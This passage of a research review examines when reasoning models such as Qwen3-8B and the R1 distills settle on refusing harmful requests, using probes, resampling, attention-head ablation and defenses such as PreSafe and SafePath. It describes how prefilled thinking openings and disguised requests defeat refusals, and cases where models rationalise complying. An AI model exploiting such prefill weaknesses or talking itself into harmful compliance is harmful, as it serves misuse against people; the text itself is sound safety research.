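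At the middle sizes, *SafeRBench* contradicts several other comparisons. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complies with harmful requests more often when thinking is on, and in the survey by Li and colleagues, thinking nearly doubled the share of unsafe answers from Qwen3-32B. The choice of requests could explain the disagreement with Ri and colleagues. Most of their harmful requests hide their purpose, and thinking may lead the model to treat those as legitimate but to refuse plainly harmful ones. But Li and colleagues used undisguised requests, so this can't be the whole explanation. Different judges and sampling settings may account for the rest.

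The Qwen3 developers trained the models for both modes, so a change of direction with model size could mean that thinking itself affects small and large models differently, or that some sizes learned to refuse better in one mode than in the other. The extra refusals at the middle sizes might also extend to harmless requests, which *SafeRBench* does not include.

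## When is the decision made once the model thinks first?

In a chat model, the first few tokens of the reply usually determine whether it refuses. Two studies seem to disagree about when this is determined in a reasoning model. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the thinking influences whether the model refuses, while Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome is already strongly predictable when thinking begins and that the rest of the block seldom changes it. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

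### Keeping the thinking text fixed

If the prompt alone settles the outcome, it shouldn't matter which thinking text the model writes. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on 2,446 prompts. Five standard test sets supplied 1,946 of them, and the other 500 were borderline prompts added because GPT-OSS-20B refused so much of the main set. For each prompt, the model wrote five thinking texts and then five answers after each text, for up to 25 answers. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance) without seeing the thinking.

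They then compared two standard deviations. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of all the scores for prompt $i$, and let $\sigma_{ij}$ be the standard deviation of only those scores that follow thinking text $j$. With $n$ prompts and $k_i$ thinking texts for prompt $i$, the two averages are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j \sigma_{ij}$$

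The paper's example is a prompt with two thinking texts. Every answer after one text scores 0, and every answer after the other scores 1. Each $\sigma_{ij}$ is then 0, because the scores don't vary once the thinking is fixed, but $\sigma_i$ is 0.5. The gap between $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_{ij}$ measures how much of the variation comes from the choice of thinking text. If the thinking had no influence, answers after both texts would have a similar mix of 0s and 1s, and the gap would be small or zero.

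| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and thinking fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Once the thinking is complete, almost no variation is left in GPT-OSS-20B, while about half is left in the two models distilled from R1. Some of what is left in those two isn't uncertainty about refusing, because two compliant answers can score differently for detail.

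These averages probably exaggerate the effect of thinking, because a standard deviation computed from 5 scores tends to be lower than one computed from 25. Suppose a model refuses in 24 of 25 runs and complies once by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is about 0.20. Within the five groups, it is 0.40 in one group and 0 in the other four, so the average is 0.08, a drop of more than half even though the thinking had no influence. The drops in the three distilled models, between 38% and 49%, are smaller than that, so the averages alone don't prove much about them. The 93% drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to be explained this way.

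Individual prompts give better evidence. For one request about identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five thinking texts. The ten answers sampled after each text all scored 0 for three of the texts and all scored 1 for the other two. Such a clean split would almost never happen if the thinking made no difference. All four models had some prompts with a similar pattern.

A small gap, however, would not show that the prompt had determined the outcome. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model could decide during the thinking and still make the same decision every time.

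### Resampling after each sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues split thinking texts into sentences to find out where in the thinking the outcome settles. They had the model write the rest of the thinking and an answer ten times from the prompt alone, then ten times from the prompt and the first sentence, then from the prompt and the first two sentences, and so on. The spread of the ten scores at each point measures how open the outcome still was.

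They did this only for prompts where the thinking clearly determined whether the model refused, meaning that $\sigma_i$ was at least 0.43 and the average $\sigma_{ij}$ was at most 0.03. If every score is 0 or 1, a standard deviation of at least 0.43 means that the model refuses in between about a quarter and three quarters of its runs. They drew 32 such prompts at random for each of two models.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread dropped sharply over the first few sentences and then stayed low. For many prompts, it collapsed after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell more gradually over the whole thinking block.

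Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation could explain the contrast, since a model that learns by imitating reasoning may produce text that looks like deliberation without actually deliberating. They also note that the two models differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

The prompts differed too, because each model was tested on the requests it was undecided about. The three examples for the distilled Llama include requests about identity theft and a fake news story meant to cause panic. Those for GPT-OSS-20B include a post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal and a question about which phrases might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. There are real reasons both to answer and to refuse requests like these, so GPT-OSS-20B may decide later because its requests were harder.

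The scale may also exaggerate the contrast, because it measures position as a fraction of the thinking block, and GPT-OSS-20B's blocks can be short. The only refusal by this model shown in the paper follows about seven brief sentences of thinking. In a block that short, each sentence takes up about a seventh of the scale, so even a decision made in the second sentence would look fairly gradual.

### How the first sentence describes the request

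The collapse after one sentence led Yamaguchi and colleagues to run a prefill experiment. They took opening sentences that R1-Distill-Llama-8B had written, used each one as the fixed start of that model's thinking, and sampled 15 continuations from each. They then repeated the experiment with the same sentences on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

Sentences with almost the same meaning led to opposite outcomes. For the identity theft request, one opening that presents the task as the model's own problem gave an average score of 0.98 in the Llama model. Another, which restates the same task as a question from someone else, gave 0.00. In total, the paper lists 28 openings for six requests. Grouping them by how they describe the request gives these average scores:

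| How the opening describes the request | Number of openings | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As something another person is asking for | 9 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Only in general terms, without naming the task | 2 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| As help that the model should give another person | 3 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| As the model's own task | 14 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The pattern is strong but has exceptions. Openings that treat the task as the model's own scored anywhere from 0.18 to 0.99 in the Llama model, and some of them differ by only a few words.

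Ordinary text continuation would explain this fairly well. In most text, someone who describes a problem as their own goes on to solve it, while someone who reports another person's request may well comment on it. The base models that Qi and colleagues tested showed the same tendency.

The two openings worded in general terms resemble the filler test described earlier because they put a sentence between the prompt and the answer without starting on the task. They mostly led to refusals, while openings that treated the same two requests as the model's own task scored at least 0.90 in both models. The content of the thinking therefore seems to matter much more than its position. However, two openings are very little evidence, and the model could still describe the request either way in the next sentence.

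The results in the Qwen model follow the same order, although the openings came from the Llama model. Yamaguchi and colleagues think both models may have learned these associations from DeepSeek-R1, their shared teacher model, but they didn't test this. A model with no connection to R1 might respond to these sentences in the same way, just because of how text usually continues.

This is clear causal evidence that the thinking matters, since only its opening sentence changed and the prompt stayed the same. When the model writes freely, the prompt makes some openings more likely than others, and sampling picks one. If the model could either comply with a request or refuse it, the outcome can therefore depend on chance in the first dozen or so words.

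### Predicting the outcome from the first thinking token

Ri and colleagues tried to predict the outcome even earlier, by training a probe on the model's activations at the first token of the thinking block. At that point the model has read the whole prompt but has written no further thinking. The probe is a logistic classifier that takes the activations, compressed to 100 numbers, and estimates the probability that the final answer will be a refusal. They tested it on examples that were not in its training data.

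Their main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that ends in refusal than to a randomly chosen case that ends in compliance. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three refusals score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two compliant cases score 0.6 and 0.1, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

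Across the four models they studied, the probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. With a cutoff that turns the scores into yes-or-no predictions, it was right about 88% of the time, averaged equally over refusals and compliant answers. (The abstract on the conference website gives slightly different figures, an AUROC of at least 0.85 and an accuracy of about 90%.)

The activations must contain information about what the model will do with the particular request, not only whether the request is harmful. The study uses both harmful and harmless requests, but these models refused the two kinds at such similar rates that detecting harm would not help the probe much. The error rates in the previous section imply that a probe that identified harmful requests perfectly, but used no other information, would reach an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.65 on the two pools combined.

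A control that used only the text, without the activations, performed close to chance. The first word of the thinking is a poor guide to whether the model will refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many outputs from R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on harmful requests. The vast majority began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even among outputs that ended in a refusal.

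Activations also seem to be more informative than text later in the block. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) made models produce an answer after each sentence of their thinking to track how the safety of the answer changed. A simple linear probe on the activations predicted safety better than every monitor that read the text. Strong monitors such as GPT-4.1-nano scored 18.9 points lower on average on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. The result held for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and for thinking texts of 500 to 4,000 tokens.

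Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the activations of eventual refusals and eventual compliant answers lie, relative to the spread within each group. This separation rises sharply at the end of the prompt, just before a chat model would start its refusal. The activations there still contain information about whether the model will refuse, even though a thinking block now follows. This is evidence against the strictest version of displacement, in which the model's state at the end of the prompt would no longer be related to whether it refuses.

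### Changing the first token

Yang, Yu and colleagues tested whether the start of the thinking affects the outcome by changing the first token of the two distilled models' output. Without this change, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B complied with 49.2% of harmful requests on StrongREJECT and R1-Distill-Llama-8B with 37.4%. When they fixed a single safety-related word as the first token, the rates dropped to 20.1% and 4.5%.

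Longer safety phrases, of up to eight tokens, did no better overall. Harmful compliance varied between 15.7% and 27.8% in the Qwen model and between 3.5% and 10.5% in the Llama model, with no steady trend. In another version, the experimenters left the text unchanged and added a refusal direction to the activations at the first generated token. Harmful compliance fell to 15.0% in Qwen and 7.4% in Llama.

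The model's state at the start of thinking can therefore control much of what follows. This doesn't quite show that it normally does, because a word about safety is a much stronger influence than the differences that arise on their own after "Okay". But the result agrees with the opening-sentence experiment and with *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, which reports that a safety reminder is needed only in the first few thinking steps.

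Yang, Yu and colleagues attribute their result to a sudden loss of the refusal signal, which they call "Onset Refusal Collapse". They took refusal directions from chat models of the same families and measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along them, averaged across layers. Over the prompt, the signal in the reasoning models partly matched that in the chat models. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models.

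The measure of the drop is how much the gap between the two models widened from the last prompt token to the first generated one, divided by the average size of the signal. Across 100 harmful prompts, it was 189% for the distilled Llama, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

Some gap would appear at this token even if the reasoning model refused every time, because the chat model is already starting its refusal there while the reasoning model is only starting to think. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of displacement than it looks. Its size also doesn't match the models' behavior. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen had by far the smallest drop but complied with more harmful requests than the Llama model, which had the largest. "Collapse" is also misleading for the distilled Llama, which started from a base model, not from the chat model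 it is compared with.

### After the first fifth of the thinking

The model seems to settle on whether to refuse early in its thinking. Ri and colleagues tested this with continuation variance, the measure $4q(1-q)$ introduced earlier, where $q$ is the share of refusals among the continuations from a partly written thinking text. On average, the variance was below 0.2 after a fifth of the thinking, and it seldom changed much afterward. For a single thinking text, a value of 0.2 means that about 95% of the continuations end the same way.

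However, an average of 0.2 could arise in different ways. Every thinking text could have a 95% majority for one outcome, or four fifths of the texts could have a certain outcome while the rest are evenly split. In the second case, the outcome for those remaining texts would still be completely open after a fifth of the thinking.

When Chen, Zhang and colleagues capped thinking at 32 tokens, compliance with disguised harmful requests stayed high. This also suggests that the decision is made early, at least for disguised requests.

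### When the thinking seems to change its mind

Thinking blocks often read like deliberation. The model may write that a request could be harmful, then suggest a harmless purpose for it, then return to the risk. Ri and colleagues tested whether these shifts affect the answer.

Three other language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) labeled each sentence of a thinking text as leaning toward compliance, leaning toward refusal or neutral, and the researchers used the majority label. Wherever the text switched between refusal and compliance, they sampled 100 answers from before the switch and 100 from after it, and checked whether the refusal rate had changed by more than chance would explain.

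Depending on the model, between 15% and 34% of the thinking texts contained a change of stance. Between 71% and 92% of these changes had no significant effect on the answer. About three quarters of the changes happened when the outcome was already settled, meaning that nearly all of the sampled answers were on one side.

| Model | Changes of stance per thinking text | Changes with a significant effect | Share without a significant effect |
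|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 92% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 87% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 72% |

GPT-OSS-20B changes stance least often, but its changes are the most likely to significantly affect the answer. This fits the finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues that the same model settles on its decision more gradually, and it makes sense for a model that learned to reason about safety policies in its thinking. Even so, at most about one in eleven of its thinking texts contains a change that significantly affects the answer.

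When a change of stance had a significant effect, the answers moved in the same direction as the text 87% to 98% of the time. So the models can reconsider a request in the thinking and act on the result, but they rarely do.

The share of stance changes that have no effect on the answer is probably a little too high. The three labeling models all agreed on only 64% of the sentences, and their overall agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A mislabeled sentence can create an apparent change of stance where the text contains none, and that change will have no effect on the answer. Removing these errors would lower the share, but hardly enough for most changes to have an effect.

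The test also covers only thinking texts that change stance. Most don't, and for those it can't show whether the thinking influenced the outcome. For example, a text may treat the request as the model's own task from start to finish. The opening-sentence experiment shows that this kind of text can cause the model to comply, but the test doesn't cover it because the stance never changes.

Results from similar work outside safety are mixed. In *reasoning theater*, a study of multiple-choice questions by the interpretability company Goodfire, the best probes identified the model's final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the thinking. But on one question about Python syntax, the model first favored one option, then switched to another at step 38, when a new detail about the language came up in its reasoning. The probe's prediction shifted sharply at the same point. Ri and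 colleagues note that early prediction like this works much less well on harder questions. Perhaps most requests in the safety tests are "easy" in the sense that they require little reasoning.

### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

Much of the disagreement comes from which requests each study looked at. Yamaguchi and colleagues took their sentence-by-sentence results from requests selected because their outcome was uncertain. If scores are 0 or 1, the continuation variance is $4\sigma^2$, so their $\sigma$ threshold of 0.43 corresponds to a continuation variance of at least 0.74 before the thinking starts. Ri and colleagues average over whole pools, in which many requests have a fairly predictable outcome, so the average can hide a minority of requests with an uncertain one.

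Yamaguchi and colleagues' broader comparison supports the same conclusion. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation was only 0.045 when the prompt was fixed and the thinking could vary. The model nearly always did the same thing with a given prompt, whatever it wrote in its thinking.

The thinking can also still affect the outcome when a probe predicts it well. Imagine that half of all requests lead to a refusal in 90% of runs and the other half in 10% of runs. A probe that detects only which half a request belongs to will have an AUROC of 0.90, in the middle of the reported range. Yet the outcome will go against the prediction in one run out of ten, and which runs those are depends only on the text the model samples after the prompt.

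The thinking could affect the outcome even if a probe predicted that outcome perfectly from the first token. A request might reliably lead the model to write a certain kind of opening sentence, and that sentence might then lead to the refusal. The probe would then be accurate, but fixing a different opening sentence would still change the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that changing the thinking changed the outcome, and a probe can't rule out that effect.

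Both sets of results are consistent with the decision usually being made in the first fifth of the thinking. For most requests, the prompt already makes one outcome much more likely, and the opening sentences of the thinking confirm it. When the prompt leaves the outcome open, as it does for a smaller group of requests, those sentences settle it, sometimes in a few words. The main exception is GPT-OSS-20B, for which some of these open cases seem to stay undecided for longer.

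In the distilled models, a few words at the start of the thinking affect the outcome about as much as the first words of the reply do in a chat model. The model still commits early, as it did without a thinking block, but often to a way of describing the request, which then leads to a refusal or a harmful answer.

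## What happens where the thinking ends and the answer begins?

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, which Qingyu Yin, Chak Tou Leong and colleagues published in October 2025, reports that in models that often comply with harmful requests, a signal associated with refusal stays strong through most of the thinking and then drops sharply within the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this the "refusal cliff" and interpret it as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment. If the opening sentences of the thinking usually settle the outcome, we would expect little to change this late.

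### Reading a refusal score at every token

The signal comes from a probe. It takes the activations $h_j$ at token $j$ and computes a refusal score,

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(w^\top h_j + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Yin and colleagues trained the probe on harmful requests from AdvBench that the model refused and harmless requests from UltraChat, a chat dataset, that the model answered. They identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the first 32 tokens of the answer. They fed in each prompt with its thinking and the closing tokens, and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token, so the probe learned only from the very end of the thinking block. With 256 examples, it was right more than 95% of the time on held-out cases, and it also did well on a separate set, JailbreakBench.

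They then applied the probe at every token, from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score climbs gradually, levels off, and then falls abruptly at the closing tokens. It levels off at about the same height as in better-aligned models of the same family. The drop is larger in deeper layers. Microsoft's Phi and the thinking version of Qwen3 show little or no drop, and in such models the score may rise at the end.

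At the final token, any probe that predicts the answer well must give a low score when the model is about to comply and a high one when it is about to refuse. The low endpoint in unsafe models and the lack of a drop in safe ones therefore mostly reflect how often these models refuse. The high plateau before the drop still needs explaining.

### Cutting the thinking short

Yin and colleagues also clipped the thinking at various lengths, inserted the closing tokens and had the model answer. With less thinking, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found more refusals in their capped runs, and the clipping test links this increase to the size of the drop.

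The closing tokens were the same in every run, so they can't cause the drop on their own. They must carry information from the thinking. The test doesn't show whether the amount of thinking or its content matters, because clipping changes both. Replacing the clipped thinking with neutral text of the same length would show whether the content matters.

### Tracing the drop to attention heads

A token can pick up information from earlier text through attention heads. These are small components, many in each layer, that draw information from earlier tokens and add it to the activations at the current one. Since the contributions add up, one can ask how far each head alone would move the probe. Yin and colleagues took the output $o_h$ of a single head $h$ at the closing tokens, set the other heads in that layer to zero, and computed

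$$s_h = w^\top W_O\, o_h + b$$

where $W_O$ is the matrix through which the layer adds its heads' outputs to the activations. A strongly negative $s_h$ means that the head pushes toward compliance.

As a made-up example, suppose three heads contribute +3, +1 and −6, and $b = 0$. The total is −2, which gives a refusal score of 0.12. Without the third head, the total is +4 and the score is 0.98.

In the real models, a small fraction of the heads, scattered over the deeper layers, had strongly negative contributions. Yin and colleagues call them "refusal suppression heads". When they switched off the most negative 10% of heads, the refusal score at the final token more than doubled. They didn't have the models write answers with that many heads off, because the text can become incoherent. Switching off about 3% brought the harmful compliance rate below 10%. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama,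 which has 1,024 attention heads, 3% is about 30 heads.

The fall in harmful compliance is better evidence than the rise in the score, which is nearly automatic because the same probe selected the heads and then measured the effect. Without any intervention, the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful replies to 31% and 32% of the JailbreakBench requests, so a rate below 10% would be a large improvement for either.

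These figures also suggest that the probe may underestimate refusals at the end of the thinking, which would make the cliff look deeper than it is. An average score that more than doubles must start below 0.5, but about 68% of these two models' replies were not harmful, and Yin and colleagues treat that share as the refusal rate. This comparison assumes that the score and the rate describe the same models.

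The experiment leaves other explanations open too. Yin and colleagues don't report the effect on harmless requests or a comparison with randomly chosen heads. Damaged text could also count as "not harmful". Their formula switches the heads off at every token, so the models may have written different thinking, and that alone could have led to the refusals. Yin and colleagues also caution that a head's output can serve several purposes at once, and that other parts of a network can compensate for a missing head.

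A similar experiment on a chat model does include the random control. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. An instruction to answer with a single letter lowered the estimated probability of a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05, wherever it appeared in the prompt. Switching off the ten heads that contributed most to the letter cut the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and partly restored the probability of a refusal. Switching off ten random heads from the same layers made little difference. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

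So a few heads can suppress a refusal where the answer begins, even in a model that writes no thinking. This makes the claim about suppression heads more plausible, but it also suggests these heads may not be specific to reasoning.

### Recognizing harm and intending to refuse

In the probe's training data, every refused request was harmful and every answered request was harmless, so a classifier that only detected harm would have separated the two groups perfectly. The plateau is therefore ambiguous, since a high score halfway through the thinking could reflect the harmfulness of the request rather than a coming refusal.

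Such a probe would have plenty of harm to detect. Yong and Bach studied cases where reasoning models reasoned their way to complying, for instance by assuming the user was a security tester. In more than 85% of these cases, the thinking also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to tell the two signals apart in three chat models. They started from the same two groups as the cliff probe, refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, and averaged each group's activations. Then they took the requests on which the models had gone wrong and checked which average these were closer to. They did this at two positions:

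| Position | Harmful requests the model answered | Harmless requests the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's request | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Last template token before the reply | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, but a few template tokens later they cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. A detector trained on the same groups of examples therefore detects harm at the first position and refusal at the second.

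The template tokens also affect how often a model refuses. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B.

A causal test supported the distinction between the harm direction and the refusal direction. The models had to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so recognizing harm called for a word that usually opens a compliant reply. Adding the harm direction to the activations for harmless requests made the models switch to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If both directions had represented the same thing, they would have had the same effect.

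If thinking blocks work like prompts in this respect, the cliff has a simpler explanation. The words of the thinking would correspond to the words of the request, and the closing tokens to the template tokens. During the thinking, the probe would mostly detect that the request is harmful, and at the closing tokens it would mostly detect whether the model was about to refuse or comply. Its score would then drop in any model that recognizes a harmful request and complies anyway, even if the model never came close to refusing.

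Results on the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama, one of the models with a cliff, favor this reading. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that for many requests, whether the model would answer or refuse was nearly fixed after a few sentences of thinking. When the model is almost certain to answer by that point, a score that tracked the coming refusal should be close to zero for most of the thinking. A plateau that stays high until the closing tokens doesn't fit this, although the two studies used different requests.

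*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives another reason to be careful when comparing scores across the boundary. In four models, activations at the prompt's last control token vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions. Activations at ordinary words vary along more than 33 in the three models for which the preprint reports a number. The tokens that close a thinking block are also control tokens, so a probe's scores on them and on the thinking before them may come from two very different kinds of activation.

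A large shift at such a token may not be specific to refusal either. Reblitz-Richardson prefilled GPT-OSS-20B's thinking with arguments for complying, and the activations moved along the refusal direction as expected. But they moved as far along about one in five randomly drawn directions with matching statistics. Yin and colleagues report no such comparison for the cliff.

The separation between the two signals seems to depend on the model and the method. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Zhao and colleagues found about 0.1 in Llama-2. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarities between 76% and 97% of the highest attainable value, in models where both directions were measurable. For GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson got 0.16 in one test and 0.98 in another, but the second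 test built both directions from overlapping examples, which makes a high value almost certain.

Within GPT-OSS-20B's thinking, where the harm and refusal directions are less entangled, their similarity was 0.49. With that much overlap, a refusal probe would respond partly to harm. According to *HARC* (2026), the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers. The drop is also largest in the deeper layers, as one would expect if the harm signal persisted to the end and only the refusal signal fell.

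Yong and Bach tracked both signals sentence by sentence in the fine-tuned s1.1-7B. In the example they present, the model first acknowledges the harm, then starts to invent innocent reasons for the request. As it does, its activations shift toward compliance and the harm signal weakens, especially between the ninth and fifteenth sentences. When they strengthened the harm signal after a sentence offering such a reason, some refusals returned. So in this model both signals change during the thinking, rather than staying flat and shifting suddenly at the end. However, this is a single example, and the directions used to measure the signals came from the chat model before fine-tuning.

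A better probe would be trained separately at each position, on refused and answered examples of both harmful and harmless requests. If harmful requests that the model goes on to answer still scored high on this probe halfway through the thinking, "suppressed intention" would be a fair description.

### Why the two groups are hard to tell apart in the middle

Ri and colleagues compared refused and answered requests within the harmful set and within the harmless set, so their comparison can't simply measure harm. Their curve looks almost like the reverse of the cliff. They computed the same measure of separation as for the prompt, at 100 evenly spaced positions in the thinking:

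$$F(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{V(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R(t)$ and $\mu_C(t)$ are the average activations of runs that end in refusal and in compliance, and $V(t)$ is the sum of the spreads within the two groups. In all four models, $F$ is high at the first token, low through the body of the thinking and high again at the end. Ri and colleagues call this the "refusal valley".

The groups are therefore hard to tell apart where the cliff score is high, and easy to tell apart once it has dropped. The two results are compatible because $F$ measures the distance between two groups, while the cliff is a change in the average level of one. A single set of invented scores for harmful requests can produce both curves. Suppose that each group has a standard deviation of 0.2, so that $V$ is 0.08 throughout:

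| Position | Average score, later refused | Average score, later answered | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thinking token | 0.80 | 0.30 | 3.1 |
| Middle of the thinking | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Closing tokens | 0.95 | 0.15 | 8.0 |

The third column rises to a high level and then drops sharply. The last column falls and then rises again. In the middle, both groups score high, perhaps because the thinking discusses the harm in both, so the score does little to predict whether the model will refuse.

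This shows that the curves can coexist, but they may not have the same cause. The valley also appears in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, and Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in those models' families.

A larger spread could also produce a valley. Most thinking texts start with the same few words, but halfway through they may contain almost anything. $V$ includes all of this variation, whether or not it is related to refusing. If the distance between the averages stayed the same and $V$ became four times as large, $F$ would fall to a quarter of its value. $F$ can therefore be low even when the outcome is settled, and the continuation experiments showed that it usually is settled by the middle of the thinking.

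### What the drop adds to displacement

The simplest form of displacement is passive, because nothing triggers the refusal. The cliff suggests a more active process. The model still represents the request as harmful when it reaches the closing tag, but information from the thinking outweighs this when the answer begins. Similarly, Kwon's chat models still represented the harm when a prefilled opening made them comply.

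This version explains the effect of empty thinking better than position does. An empty block has the same tags as a full one, but it contains no plan or excuse to influence the closing tokens. This version also allows for models such as Phi, which answer after a thinking block but show no drop in refusal score. The new position seems to make suppression possible, and whether it happens depends on the model's training and on what the thinking contains.

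The suppressed signal need not be an old refusal, since the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama, which started from a base model, has a cliff too.

The closing tokens could also be decisive even if the decision is made early in the thinking, provided the attention heads at those tokens carry information from the thinking into the answer. The outcome could then be predictable from the second sentence of the thinking, and switching off those heads hundreds of tokens later could still change it.

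## Can the refusal be made to hold with thinking in front of it?

Developers can try to restore a refusal at any of the four positions where the earlier experiments changed the outcome: the end of the prompt, the first words of the thinking, the body of the thinking, or the closing tag. Methods exist for all four, and most reduce harmful compliance on the tests their inventors chose. On harder tests, many also make the model refuse far more harmless requests.

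### Deciding before the thinking starts

The distilled R1 models refuse much better with thinking off, so Chen and colleagues tried to keep that behavior with thinking on. Their method, PreSafe, starts by sending requests to a safe model, which can be the reasoning model with its thinking off, and recording which ones it refuses. They use these records to train a small classifier built on BERT, an older language model that doesn't generate text. For each request $x$, the classifier gives a probability $p'(x)$ that a safe model would refuse. It takes far less compute to run than a reasoning model, so it can label many more requests.

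They then fine-tune the reasoning model with a temporary extra layer attached. This layer, a linear head, works like the probes described earlier. It takes the average of the model's last-layer activations over the prompt and computes its own refusal probability $p(x)$. The quantity that the training lowers has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{examples}} + \lambda \big[-p' \log p - (1-p') \log (1-p)\big]$$

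The first part is ordinary training on examples, in which harmless requests are followed by thinking and an answer, and harmful ones by a refusal with no thinking. The second part is smallest when the head agrees with the classifier. If the classifier gives a request 0.9 and the head gives it 0.2, the bracket is about 1.47, and if both give 0.9, it is about 0.33. The gradient passes through the head into the model, so the model learns to make "this should be refused" easy to read from its activations over the prompt. The developers remove the head after training, so the finished model needs no extra computation to run.

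Chen and colleagues trained six models this way on about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests that GPT-5 had written. Harmful compliance fell from 26–67% to 3–7% on StrongREJECT and from 51–64% to 14–25% on WildJailbreak. Scores in mathematics and science stayed about the same in the two models they checked.

For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they also trained a version without the second part of the loss:

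| Training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Examples only | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Examples and head | 5.4% | 18.8% |

The examples alone provide about nine tenths of the improvement on openly harmful requests but only a quarter on disguised ones, where the head provides the rest. A model can probably learn from examples to open with a refusal when a request is plainly harmful, but with a disguised request it also has to recognize the harm. The head averages over the whole prompt, including the words of the request, and Zhao and colleagues found that those words mostly encode harm. So PreSafe may work more by improving recognition than by moving a decision forward.

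Chen and colleagues tried to transfer the old behavior more directly, by training the model with thinking on to match the next-token probabilities it gives with thinking off. This worked less well, improving safety only a little.

PreSafe's effect on over-refusal is less clear. On 500 harmless requests from Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 11.4%, and in the other five models the change was between −6.4 and +4.8 points. But Alpaca is a weak test of over-refusal, because it is a general collection of instructions and few of them sound dangerous. Qwen3-4B also supposedly refused 16.8% of these ordinary requests before PreSafe, which suggests that the judge counted other things as refusals.

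All of the attacks in the paper change the request and leave the model's output alone, so they don't show what happens if someone prefills the first words of the thinking, which would skip the position where PreSafe teaches the model to refuse.

### A reminder in the first few sentences

SafePath (Jeung et al., 2025) starts the thinking block with a short primer about thinking of safety first. In one version the software inserts the primer, and in another the model learns to write it. SafePath doesn't train the rest of the thinking, so the model continues from the primer on its own.

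The primer sometimes works well, as it should if a few words in this position often settle the outcome. When Ri and colleagues inserted it, harmful compliance dropped from 70.6% to 30.7% in Olmo-3-7B-Think, but only from 86.9% to 68.2% in Qwen3-8B. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, tested the trained version and found almost no effect. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful replies to 63.6% of StrongREJECT requests before the training and 64.9% after it.

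*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* introduces SafeThink, a method for models that reason about images as well as text. A second model scores the safety of each thinking step as it appears. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and lets the reasoning model try again.

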